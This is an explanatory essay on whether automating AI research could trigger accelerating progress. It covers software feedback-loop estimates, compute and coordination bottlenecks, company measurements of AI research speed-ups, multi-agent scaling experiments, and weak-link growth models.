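| 0.7 | 40 days | 98 days | 435 days | 1,605 days |
| 1 | 30 days | 30 days | 30 days | 300 days |
| 1.3 | 26 days | 16 days | 7 days | 162 days |
| 3 | 19 days | 5 days | 11 hours | 80 days |

The 30-day figure is a guess. Forethought estimates that human researchers double the efficiency of AI software about every six months, and that AI might cut this to a month or two. It reasons that training a leading model takes far more computing than running it, so the computers that trained it could then run hundreds of thousands of copies. But the first systems able to do the research might be very slow. If they needed thousands of seconds to do what an expert does in one second, ten million copies would do only as much work as a few thousand experts.

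Even a fading loop could bring a lot of progress. With an r of 0.7, software would become about 30 times better in the first ten months. Forethought's conservative case for the decade after parity requires models to become about 10,000 times cheaper to run. With hardware fixed, this would take about twelve years with an r of 0.7 and about six months with an r of 1.3.

For any r above 1, the formula eventually gives infinite performance (after 203 days if r is 1.3). That is impossible, so r would have to fall as software approached the limit of what the hardware allowed. Forethought sees no good reason to expect this limit to be only slightly above human ability, since humans are probably just the first species on Earth clever enough to do science.

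The threshold also follows from the idea production function. If research effort is proportional to the level of software, growth accelerates when r, which equals λ/β, is above 1. With no stepping on toes, λ is 1 and r is 1/β. Bloom and colleagues' work on the American economy gives a ratio of 0.32, far below the threshold, but their β of 0.2 for computer chips gives an r of 5. The case for a software feedback loop therefore requires AI software to behave more like chips than like technology on average.

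### How Forethought estimated r

Researchers can estimate r before AI does all the research, because r should describe human research too. When research effort grows at a steady rate for a long time, cumulative research grows at the same rate. So r is roughly the growth rate of software performance divided by the growth rate of research effort.

For example, the efficiency of a typical computer algorithm has improved by about 28% a year on problems with large amounts of data. The number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7% a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of 4. Forethought calls the assumptions behind this figure questionable and warns against relying on it.

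Epoch AI has made more careful estimates, measuring effort by the number of researchers in a field. The table includes its central estimates as Forethought reports them.

| Field | r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (a method for allocating resources) | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (amount of training data needed) | 1.6 |
| Programs that solve logical formulas | 3.5 |
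| Algorithms in general (Forethought's rough estimate) | 4 |

Forethought puts the most weight on image recognition, which resembles today's leading AI more closely than the other fields do. The plausible range for r there is 0.8 to 2.4, so it could be above or below the threshold. This estimate also concerns the computing power needed to *train* a model, whereas the loop in the toy model depends on the computing power needed to *run* one. For language models, Forethought had only a preliminary analysis by Epoch AI, which suggested an r at least as high.

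From there, Forethought relies on judgement. It raises the estimate by up to a factor of two because developers can combine better training with other improvements, such as fine-tuning a model after its main training. It allows up to another factor of two for abilities that no earlier model had, which efficiency figures don't measure. The resulting range is about 1 to 4. The second adjustment is hard to check because nobody knows how many doublings of efficiency a new ability is worth.

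Forethought then lowers the range to between 0.5 and 2 because its scenario keeps the amount of hardware fixed. The threshold is in the middle of this range, so the estimates give no strong reason to expect either acceleration or fading.

### Whether scarce computing would stop the loop

The main objection to the software feedback loop is that AI researchers need computing power for experiments. Testing a new training method usually means training a model with it. All the estimates of r for AI come from a period when computing power was growing fast, so they may overstate how much progress came from researchers' work rather than from having more computers.

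Suppose software performance grows by 60% a year, the number of researchers by 30% and the computing power for experiments by 90%. If only researchers matter, r is 60/30, or 2. But if researchers and computing matter equally, research input grows at the average of the two rates, 60%, and r is 1.

Fixed hardware could also raise the threshold. When software improves, the same computers can run more AI researchers, but the number of chips available for experiments doesn't grow. If researchers and computing matter equally, doubling the researchers alone raises research input by only 41% (the square root of 2 is 1.41). Progress would then accelerate only if r were above 2.

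Forethought replies that better software also reduces the computing each experiment needs. If an experiment needs half as much, the same chips can run twice as many experiments. Both inputs then double, and the threshold is back at 1. For instance, if somebody found a way to train a model as capable as GPT-3 on a laptop, every researcher with a laptop could run experiments that once needed a data centre.

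This reply works only if smaller experiments are informative. AI companies want to know what will improve their largest models, and a method that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one. Forethought offers some evidence that small experiments are useful: OpenAI predicted certain properties of GPT-4 from models that used less than a thousandth as much computing power. Forethought also expects AI researchers to find errors before experiments start and to stop experiments as soon as the results are clear. But it concedes that past researchers may have had an advantage that fixed hardware would remove. Each time computers became more powerful, researchers could look for methods that had not worked on smaller machines, and they may have found the easy ones first.

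Training time is another obstacle, because the main training run of a leading model can take months. If each generation of AI took that long to train, doublings could not shrink to a few days. Forethought suggests that developers could use some of their efficiency gains to shorten training. With a 30-fold gain, they could cut a two-month run to about three weeks and still train a model with ten times as much effective computing. Each run could then be shorter than the last, though the early ones would still delay the loop. Limits on how many researchers can usefully work at once would slow it further.

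Scarce computing therefore seems more likely to weaken the loop than to stop software progress. But r may be so close to the threshold that a weaker loop would make progress slow down instead of speeding up.

### Loops through chips and the wider economy

AI companies would probably keep buying more and better chips, which could sustain acceleration even if software alone could not. Forethought gives rough odds that each of three feedback loops would keep progress accelerating by itself: about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology (AI designs better chips), and 80% for chip production (AI and robots also build the factories that make the chips).

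The chip technology loop has better odds because hardware research has had higher returns. Forethought cites an r of about 7 for computing hardware over its history and about 5 for AI chips between 2006 and 2022, though it says both may be too high. Chip production has the best odds, since a company can make more chips of an existing design without new ideas. But both loops are slower than the software loop, because a company can install new software in its data centres within days, while a new chip takes months to manufacture and a new factory takes years to build.

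*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines such loops in one semi-endogenous growth model. The model has several research sectors, and research or automation in one makes research in the others more productive. For example, better AI software can speed up chip design, and better chips can run more AI. The model also has an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive, meaning its rate keeps rising, if the two kinds of loop together are strong enough to overcome fishing out.

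A simplified example with only software and chips shows how weak loops can add up. Suppose the total amount of thinking that AI can do doubles, and count how much further growth this causes:

- AI does all the software research, and r for software is 0.7. Software research doubles, so software improves by 0.7 of a doubling.
- AI does 5% of chip research, and r for chips is 5. Chip research increases by about 0.05 of a doubling, so chips improve by 5 × 0.05, or 0.25 of a doubling.
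- The extra thinking raises economic output by 10%, and companies spend the same share of it on chips as before. They buy 10% more chips, which is another 0.14 of a doubling.

With the software and chip technology loops alone, each doubling leads to 0.95 of a further doubling, so progress would slow. The economic loop raises the total to 1.09, which is enough for growth to accelerate, although none of the loops could sustain it alone. The example assumes that faster AI work can partly make up for the 95% of chip research that people still do. AI contributes less if some of that human work limits how fast the rest can proceed.

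The simulation by Davidson and colleagues follows the same logic, with numbers based on trends in AI progress. When AI fully automates software research and 5% of research in the other sectors, the model reaches a singularity, a date at which its equations give infinite growth, within six years. The result means that growth would keep accelerating until it reached a limit that the model leaves out.

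Automating *all* software research is a very strong assumption, even if automating 5% of other research sounds modest. The six-year forecast also depends on returns to research staying similar as technology moves far beyond its present level. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks do not overturn their result if AI takes over further tasks fast enough. Someone who thinks the last few tasks will take decades to automate can therefore accept the model but reject the forecast.

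### What AI companies have measured

AI already does a large share of the work at leading AI companies, so the early effects of a feedback loop might be visible. Measurements published in late 2026 range from no significant speed-up to a sevenfold one, but they measure different things.

Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its progress, the news site Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026). Its internal index of AI capabilities had risen at a steady rate, even though AI wrote most of the company's production code. About 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but the company credited this to more computing and organisational investment.

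A month later, the company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, seemed to disagree. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. The article uses the term for any AI help in designing, training and debugging the next system, which is much less than a loop that runs without people.

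The two statements can both be true. AI could be a major factor in progress by supplying much of the extra research effort needed as the easier discoveries are used up, while the capability index stayed on trend. A company can also release models more often without improving them faster.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found a clear speed-up. METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. It relied mainly on an index that combines scores from many tests. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as over the previous year and a half (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

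The estimated speed-up depends on the analysis. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other ways of treating the tests give estimates between 1.1 and 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the speed-up, and tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Outsiders cannot properly check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Most of the tests also have clear answers, so progress on messier work may have sped up less.

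Another possible explanation is that Anthropic got the benefit of reasoning models later than OpenAI did. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running page of comments, points out that progress at OpenAI also became about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced models trained to reason at length. Nobody attributed that change to AI doing the research, because AI agents were not good enough yet. Anthropic's models showed no such jump until late 2025. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* supports the link between reasoning models and faster progress. It found that an earlier acceleration coincided with these models and with heavier use of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, although one of its four measures showed no acceleration. METR itself thinks that causes other than AI probably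 played a larger part in late 2025 than they do now, so the two explanations partly agree.

If METR is right, AI must have sped up Anthropic's researchers by much more than twofold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, explains why in her own post, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). Models improve through better algorithms and more training computing. If each normally supplies half the progress, and computing keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the total. Finding better algorithms takes both research labour and computing for experiments. If these matter equally, labour has to speed up ninefold, the square of three.

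Cotra allows for some uncertainty in these numbers and arrives at four to nine times. She then raises the estimate to perhaps ten, because faster progress also uses up the easy improvements faster. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times, but self-reports are weak evidence, since people can easily overestimate how long a task would have taken without help. Cotra's calculation still shows that a tenfold speed-up in labour is compatible with a twofold speed-up in progress.

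OpenAI published a narrower measure. In Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the company's chief scientist argues for tracking how well a model predicts text that it did not see in training. Before each new token, a language model assigns a probability to every possibility. Its loss is lower when it gives higher probabilities to the tokens that actually come next:

loss = average of −ln(probability of the actual next token)

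perplexity = e^loss

A model with a perplexity of 2 is as uncertain, on average, as a person guessing a coin toss. OpenAI measured the loss on code from its own files after pretraining, the first stage of training.

Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures for models since GPT-3.5 in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. If the loss is measured in natural logarithms, perplexity went from falling by 2% a year to falling by 14%. Standard scaling laws, which predict a model's loss from its size, data and computing, would have suggested a slowdown.

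The ratio is high partly because the loss had been falling slowly before, so it does not mean that research at OpenAI became seven times as fast. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. OpenAI's models improved greatly during that time, but mostly through later stages of training. If the loss had fallen three times as fast in that earlier period, the same recent progress would count as a speed-up of only 2.4 times.

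Pretraining loss does not measure the effect of those later stages. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, raises the same problem and publishes Anthropic's loss curve. A company could therefore show a large speed-up in loss and a small one on a capability index, or the reverse, depending on which stage of training it had improved.

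The cause of OpenAI's acceleration is also uncertain. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), gw, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved its problems in early 2026 and could apply two years of ordinary human research at once, using computing power it had not yet exploited. The commenter treats this as the default explanation, and it fits the long flat stretch before the acceleration. Part of the acceleration might even be a measurement error, because OpenAI tested its models on only a small amount of text. Mowshowitz doubts this, but reports that the philosopher Toby Ord is concerned about it.

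Jakub Pachocki, who wrote OpenAI's post, thinks AI could bring a burst of advances in pretraining as early as 2027. Cotra says that if Anthropic's acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation points to superintelligence within a year. By her own argument, though, this would require a lot, because AI's help has to keep growing just to hold progress at twice its old pace. A one-time doubling of the pace could therefore happen even with an r below 1. The clearest sign of an r above 1 would be progress that kept getting faster while computing power stayed the same, but leading companies have kept adding computing power.

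## How many researchers can usefully work at once

The forecasts for the decade after parity and for the software feedback loop both assume that technology can advance at any speed if enough researchers work on it. Because of the stepping-on-toes effect, each extra researcher adds less, but the total keeps rising. With Forethought's usual values for λ and β, about 1.5 billion times today's research effort would double the level of technology in ten minutes. In Forethought's aggressive case, research effort passes that multiple in the seventh year.

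Trammell finds this implausible because, as his robot factory illustrates, some steps have to follow others, however many engineers are on the team. He argues that a factory with twice the workers, machines and land can at least double its output by doing the same thing twice, but two research teams that do the same work produce two copies of one blueprint, and the second copy is worth almost nothing. More researchers therefore speed up progress only if somebody can divide the work into different useful tasks and then combine the results.

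### A limit that tools can raise

Trammell's name for the tools and methods that make this possible is parallelization technology. One example is the software Anthropic developed to coordinate teams of AI agents. In his model, useful research effort is the smaller of two quantities:

useful effort = min(S, P)

S is raw research effort, as before, and P is the most effort that current tools can put to use. If a laboratory has 200 researchers and its tools can coordinate 500, hiring more people helps. If it has 5,000, the last 4,500 add nothing until the tools improve. In practice, the benefit of extra people would presumably fade gradually rather than stop at a fixed number.

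Trammell thinks that the number of researchers who can usefully work at once (P) has usually risen fast enough that a shortage of researchers limited research more than P did. If he is right, we can learn little about P from historical data, because it rarely limited research.

AI could quickly increase the number of researchers. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate that OpenAI's computers can produce about ten trillion tokens a day. An AI system uses roughly half a million tokens on a task that takes a human researcher a day, so those computers could do the work of about 20 million researchers, compared with the thousands that leading AI companies employ. The plausible range is 2 million to 200 million, assuming expert-level AI needs no more computing power than today's systems. Chan and colleagues warn that the usual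 growth models may fail for such large numbers, since economists have only checked them against growth of a few per cent a year.

### Three cases

What happens after automation depends on how fast P rises. Trammell describes three cases in words, and the software feedback loop gives a simple way to quantify them. In that loop, raw effort doubles each time software performance doubles. Because of fishing out, useful effort must double 1/r times per doubling of performance to keep progress steady, where r measures the returns to software research. Let p be the number of times P doubles for each doubling of software performance.

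- If p is at least 1, coordination keeps up with the number of AI researchers. The usual result holds, and progress accelerates if r is above 1.
- If p is between 1/r and 1, coordination falls behind, but useful effort still grows faster than ideas get harder to find. Progress accelerates, though more slowly.
- If p equals 1/r, useful effort grows just fast enough to offset fishing out. Automation may raise the growth rate, but growth does not keep accelerating.

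If p is lower still, progress slows down again. In the table, r is 2, the first doubling of software performance takes 30 days, and P limits research from the start.

| p | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 7.5 days | 1.3 days | 99 days |
| 0.75 | 15 days | 6 days | 155 days |
| 0.5 | 30 days | 30 days | 300 days |
| 0.25 | 60 days | 143 days | 738 days |

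The room for error shrinks as r gets closer to 1. Chan and colleagues average published estimates for three fields of AI research and get a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. With those values and no other bottleneck, software progress would become ten times faster in about a year and a half. But 1/r would be 0.72, so the acceleration would disappear if P rose by 0.72 of a doubling each time instead of a full one.

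An r below 1 still rules out an explosion on fixed hardware, but an r above 1 is no longer enough to show that one would happen, because the outcome also depends on p. Trammell says researchers have barely studied this part of the problem.

### Sequence and coordination

No company could have enough chips to run every possible experiment at once and keep the best result, because there are far too many possibilities. Trammell considers a model with ten trillion parameters, each of which can take only two values. With today's storage, a device that held every possible version of this model would be so big that light could not cross it in the age of the universe. Researchers therefore have to choose which experiments to run, and they need the results of earlier ones to choose well.

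The experiments also contain steps that must happen in order. A training run is a long series of calculations, each of which starts from the result of the last. More chips let a company do more runs at once, but finishing a single run sooner takes a technical advance, such as faster chips.

Computer scientists have a formula for this limit, Amdahl's law, which *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies to work that people do with AI. If a share s of a job must run in sequence and N workers split the rest, then

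speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s) / N)

If a tenth of a one-year project has to be done in sequence, the project takes at least five weeks, even with unlimited workers. *The Novelty Bottleneck* also cites the standard reply to this limit, Gustafson's law, which says that people with more computers tend to take on bigger problems instead of finishing the same ones sooner. Millions of AI researchers could likewise work on thousands of technologies at once, though this would not help someone waiting for a particular one.

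The number of useful researchers is also limited by how well they can coordinate their thinking. A million researchers are useful only if they make different plans, learn from one another's results and combine what they find. Brooks's law, an old rule about software projects, holds that the cost of communication grows with the square of the team's size. Ten people form 45 pairs who might need to talk, and a thousand people form almost 500,000.

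AI researchers have some advantages over people in working together. A new copy can start with everything an existing copy knows, whereas a new human colleague needs years of education and some months to settle in. Copies can share code and experiment logs directly, and they presumably won't leave to start a rival company. Trammell expects the number of researchers who can work together to jump once, by a large amount, when AI replaces people. In a conversation published by Epoch AI, he adds that developers could build bigger minds instead of more of them, so that fewer researchers would have to explain their ideas to each other.

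The disadvantage is that copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr, who disagreed with him. *Athanor* (2026) describes a small example, in which four AI agents spent 104 hours training a small language model to follow instructions. Their model slightly outscored the developer's own version. The agents built on one another's work, but they all settled early on one recipe. The recipe worked, so this might have been good judgement, but a team that agrees so soon will not find out whether another approach was better. Trammell expects developers to eventually make AI teams more varied than human ones, because a neural network is much easier to alter than a brain.

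### If extra researchers help less and less

Forethought considers a related limit in a footnote, which credits Trammell with the point. AI researchers would first take on the tasks that are easiest to do in parallel, so each further increase in their number would help less than the last. To represent this, the footnote replaces the idea production function with a logarithm and leaves out fishing out:

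growth of A = θ × ln(S)

To match a λ of 0.75 today, 1% more effort must raise the growth rate by 0.75% of its value. When the growth rate is θ ln(S), 1% more effort raises it by 1/ln(S) percent, so Forethought measures S in units that make ln(S) equal to 1.33 at the start. Technology grows by 1.5% a year at that point, so the constant θ (theta) is 0.015/1.33, or about 0.01125.

In the conservative case, effort then rises ten-million-fold, which adds 16.12 to ln(S) and brings it to 17.45. Growth becomes 0.01125 × 17.45, or 19.6% a year, 13 times the starting rate. With a fixed λ of 0.75 and no fishing out, the same rise in effort would have made growth 178,000 times as fast.

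Forethought compares 19.6% growth with the 15% needed for a tenfold speed-up. This is too generous, because growth reaches 19.6% only at the end of the ten years. If effort grows fivefold a year, the speed-up rises linearly from 1 to 13 and averages 7, so the decade brings 70 years of progress. Fishing out lowers this further. The next table uses a β of 2.4 and ordinary growth of 1.25% a year wherever it includes fishing out.

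| Growth in research effort | Fixed λ of 0.75, with fishing out | Logarithm, no fishing out | Logarithm, with fishing out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-fold a year | 280 years | 70 years | 38 years |
| 25-fold a year | 660 years | 131 years | 53 years |

Whether a century of progress could fit into a decade depends heavily on which of two curves is used, and the two look alike over the range economists have observed. The logarithm is only one way to represent the limit, and it doesn't account for better coordination tools, which could raise the numbers in the last two columns considerably.

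### How teams of AI agents perform

Trammell proposes to measure the limit directly. Researchers would give larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training the small language model NanoGPT more efficiently, and see how far each group gets from the same starting point in a fixed time. This helps to separate the effect of crowding from the growing difficulty of sustained progress. Repeating the test with better coordination software would show how much larger a useful group can be. He also suggests checking which past improvements to NanoGPT work independently, and so could have been found at the same time, and which depend on one another, and so probably had to come in sequence.

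Several teams published experiments of roughly this kind in 2026. The largest, *Agensh* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026), tested how well groups of agents could rebuild existing programs from scratch within six hours, without internet access. A single agent's version of pandoc, a document converter, passed 34% of the tests. The figure rose to 51% with 128 agents and 55% with 1,024. Each doubling of the group added about 2.4 percentage points up to 128 agents and about 1.4 after that.

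The same experiment gives an estimate of λ for AI agents. Eight agents took about 90 minutes to pass 30% of the pandoc tests, and 128 agents took about 30 minutes. Sixteen times as many agents were about three times as fast, which corresponds to a λ of 0.4. This estimate is crude because it comes from one program and a few checkpoints. If λ stayed at 0.4 for any number of researchers, and β fell in proportion, Forethought's conservative case would still produce about 175 years of progress in a decade. But the gains shrank beyond 128 agents, which is a reason to doubt that λ would stay at 0.4. Rebuilding a program is also unusually easy to divide among agents, since the program has many separate features and the agents know what the result should do.

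Crowding sets in sooner when only the single best solution counts. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, gave up to 100 agents problems such as speeding up programs for graphics chips and writing formal proofs. When agents worked alone, the first 20 already brought 60% to 94% of the gain from 100. Wang and colleagues explain this with a formula for the best of N independent attempts:

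expected best score ≈ average score + standard deviation × √(2 ln N)

By this formula, going from a hundred attempts to a million raises the expected gain over the average only from about 3.0 to 5.3 standard deviations. On all four tasks where Wang and colleagues tried a team of 100, it scored lower than a team of 64.

Ten separate teams of ten did best overall. They beat the single team of 100 by 8% to 30%, and across all 12 tasks they scored 27% higher on average than 100 agents working alone. Members of a team could build on one another's discoveries, while the separate teams could pursue different ideas. Putting one agent in charge of each team made the results worse. The groups in *Agensh* had no manager either, and at 128 agents they began to specialise and agree on procedures by themselves. Division of labour can still help. In all seven comparisons in *AReaL-RSI* (2026), agents that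 shared their experience and had specialised roles wrote faster chip programs than agents that only shared experience.

These are improvements in parallelization technology, because only the agents' organisation changed. They show that P can rise, but not whether it could keep doubling as the number of AI researchers doubles.

The results closest to Trammell's proposal are mixed. *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026) tested four agents in parallel on nanochat, a small language model much like NanoGPT, and found no gain over one agent, although parallel agents helped on its three other tasks. *AutoScientists* (2026) reported an improvement on a nanochat task and attributed it to three teams working at the same time on the network design, the training schedule and the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the model's parameters. Four agents may be of little use if they all try similar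 changes.

*AIRA_2* (2026) fits its results with a formula in which performance depends on the product of the logarithm of the number of agents and the logarithm of time. The formula fits closely and its shape resembles Forethought's variant, but it had diminishing returns built in before it was fitted to the results.

So far, how long each agent works has not been the main limit in these tests. On one machine-learning task, Wang and colleagues found that an agent's average score rose only from 52.0 after six hours to 52.7 after twelve, and that two agents working together for six hours did better than one working for twelve. The agents seem to run out of good ideas before they run out of time. Physical experiments can also run side by side. In *ENPIRE* (2026), each AI agent tested its ideas on its own robot, and adding more agent-robot pairs greatly reduced the time it took to find a reliable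 way of controlling the robots. However, each extra agent needed another robot, and adding robots would not shorten any single trial.

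## Research tasks that AI does not take over

Better coordination would let more AI researchers work at once, but it would not help with a task that AI cannot do at all. If the rest of the research depends on that task, it is a weak link, and how fast people can do it limits how fast the rest can go. Erdil and Besiroglu complained in 2023 that many arguments of this kind did not include an estimate of the limit. Economists have since made some estimates, which range from a barely noticeable speed-up to an enormous one.

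### How a slow task limits a fast one

Suppose the bakery's research consists of writing recipes and tasting loaves. If X₁ and X₂ are the amounts of each task that the staff complete, then

research output = (½ × X₁^((σ−1)/σ) + ½ × X₂^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

where σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution between the tasks. If σ is 0.5, the inner exponents are −1 and the formula reduces to 2 / (1/X₁ + 1/X₂). With one unit of each task, output is 1.

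Now suppose software writes recipes a thousand times as fast, while tasting is as slow as before. Output rises to 2 / (0.001 + 1), or 1.998. An infinite supply of recipes would raise it to 2. Output increases because the tasters can pick the most promising recipes, but they can't taste more loaves than before.

| σ | Output if one task is 10 times as fast | 1,000 times as fast | Infinitely fast |
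|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.34 | 1.35 | 1.35 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.75 | 2.5 | 6.0 | 8 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | no limit |

Whenever σ is below 1, output has a ceiling. The ceiling is higher if the bakery can move its recipe writers to tasting once software has replaced them. This would double the amount of tasting and, with a σ of 0.5, raise the ceiling from 2 to 4.

### Infinite software

The same reasoning applies to a whole economy. If the tasks that account for a share s of its costs become infinitely productive, and nothing else changes, output rises by a factor of

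(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Software is about 2% of the American economy. If the elasticity of substitution (σ) between software and everything else is 0.5, infinite software would multiply output by 1/0.98, or about 1.02. Charles Jones (2026) concludes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that Americans would be "just 2% richer with infinite software".

This result covers only the work that software does now. Software that also designed drugs or ran factories would take over tasks outside the 2%. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) therefore also considers the case where AI does all cognitive work. It assumes that this work accounts for a third of GDP and that σ is 0.3, which gives a gain of about 19%. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports the same gain from a later essay by Jones, where cognitive work makes up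 half of all inputs. The two gains match only if the essay uses a lower σ of about 0.2.

In both calculations, everyone who used to do the automated work sits idle. If those people and their equipment moved to the remaining tasks and were just as useful there, the gain in the one-third case would be 78% instead of 19%, which would still be far from explosive growth.

Conversable Economist suggests that even if the effect on GDP is small, faster progress against cancer, heart disease and Alzheimer's might matter more to people than anything AI does for economic growth.

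The evidence that σ is below 1 is fairly good for the economy as a whole. Computer chips have about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet American businesses' spending on computers fell from about 4.3% of their income around 2000 to 3.0% recently. If computers could easily replace everything else, firms should have spent a growing share on them as they got cheaper. Jones and Tonetti also cite studies of how easily capital replaces labour, most of which find an elasticity between 0.3 and 0.7. They treat these as upper limits on σ, because firms in those studies could also automate more tasks.

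### What would have happened without new automation

To find out how much automation has contributed to growth, Jones and Tonetti needed a record of which tasks machines had taken over and when, but none existed. They used ChatGPT's Deep Research, an AI tool that searches for and summarises sources, to list essential tasks in several American sectors. Each task had to be something people could in principle do and had to have existed decades ago, such as attaching tyres to a car. They then used the tool to estimate how far firms had automated each task at different dates.

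By this measure, machines did about a third of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. Each year they took over about 1.7% of the tasks that people still did. Jones and Tonetti combined these figures with official data on output, capital and labour, using the equation

TFP growth = baseline growth + capital's share of income × (improvement of machines − improvement of people)

Baseline growth, which includes people getting better at their tasks and any other source of TFP growth, is about −0.1% a year. Machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. With a capital share of 0.35, TFP growth is −0.1 + 0.35 × 3.6, or about 1.2% a year, which matches the official figure.

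They then imagined that machines had kept improving after 1950 but had never taken over another task. Tractors and calculators would have kept getting better, but firms would have spent a shrinking share of their money on them, because the tasks that people did would have limited output. Capital's share of income would have fallen almost to zero, and so would the contribution of better machines. TFP growth in private business between 1950 and 2023 would have been 87% lower.

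If this is right, AI would contribute much more by taking over new tasks than by getting better at the ones computers already do, because faster computing helps little when work is held up by a task that people still do.

The 87% depends heavily on σ, however. It falls to 57% if σ is 0.1 and rises above 100% if σ is 0.5. If automation had proceeded at half the rate that ChatGPT estimated, the minimum advantage of machines over people, on which the argument depends, would shrink from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. In the January 2026 version of their paper, Jones and Tonetti called the use of ChatGPT the weak link in their results. That version put the loss at essentially all TFP growth, while Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk they gave in February, credits automation with around half of past growth, though perhaps on a different measure.

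### Two simulations of the future

Jones and Tonetti also simulate what happens when machines take over tasks in research as well as in production. More automation raises output, higher output pays for more research, and research produces better machines that can take over more tasks. They run the model with two sets of input values.

If AI continues the past pattern of private business, economic growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would be with constant growth. If machines throughout the economy instead improve as fast as they did in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and nears 10% by 2040. In that case, income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless people must always do some essential task.

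Whether growth explodes in this model depends on a number that Jones and Tonetti call Φ (phi), which plays the same role as r in the software feedback loop. It is approximately

Φ = (improvement of people + automation rate / (1 − σ)) / growth of output

Growth can keep accelerating without limit if Φ is above 1. In the slow scenario, which uses private-business figures, Φ is (0.5 + 1.7/0.7) / 3, or about 1. With an automation rate of 4%, as in the computer industry, it is about 2. A more exact calculation for the slow scenario gives 0.95, in which case growth would eventually settle at 19% a year, but only after a very long transition. Weak links slow the acceleration in both scenarios but do not necessarily prevent it.

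Jones and Tonetti call their numbers preliminary, and some have changed. In January, their main forecast had output only 4% above trend by 2040 and 19% above it by 2060. In slides from May, Jones gives growth of 2.6% instead of 2.5% in the slow scenario, and 13% by 2040 in the fast one. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post from July, describes a version with a σ of 0.2 and the same 13%. The slow forecast has hardly changed since March, but growth in the fast one is now noticeably faster.

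In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) points out that new ideas in the model improve all tasks in a fixed pattern, whereas companies would have strong reasons to aim research at whichever tasks were holding them back. Jones's own account supports this, since he says weak links are scarce and therefore earn high returns. In the bakery, once recipes are free, any method that doubles the speed of tasting doubles output. But aiming research at a slow task helps only if research can speed it up. Doctors have long wanted a quick test of whether a drug prevents dementia, and the incentive alone has not produced one.

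Coey also objects that the model has no separate AI sector. An idea for a better training method counts the same as an idea for a better tractor, so AI cannot improve AI faster than it improves everything else. The model also doesn't let a company create more digital workers by running more copies of an AI system. Adding these features would presumably speed up the forecast, though Coey has not built such a model and acknowledges that suggesting additions is far easier than making them work.

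Another problem is that the data end between 2017 and 2023, before most of the recent progress in AI. Even the fast scenario bases its speed on computer makers between 1987 and 2017. Coey was responding to the January version, which had only the historical scenario and not the computer-industry one, but the objection applies to both scenarios. A model fitted to decades in which machines took over about 2% of the remaining tasks each year cannot show whether AI will take over tasks at the same rate.

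### Weak links within research

Weak links in research matter more for the arrival of new technologies than weak links in the economy. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025) applies the same kind of formula to research alone. In his model, people do some research tasks and machines, which include instruments such as microscopes as well as computers, do the rest. A laboratory divides a fixed budget between people and machines as well as it can, so it can shift spending towards whatever is slow.

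Machines and other non-labour inputs account for about a third of research spending. With a σ of 0.5, the value used in Jones's main examples, research would be (1 − 1/3)^(−2), or 2.25, times as fast if all of those inputs became infinitely productive. But better software does not make a building or a particle accelerator infinitely productive. If AI could make only half of those inputs infinitely productive, research would be 1.44 times as fast, and a technology that is 50 years away at the present pace would still be about 35 years away.

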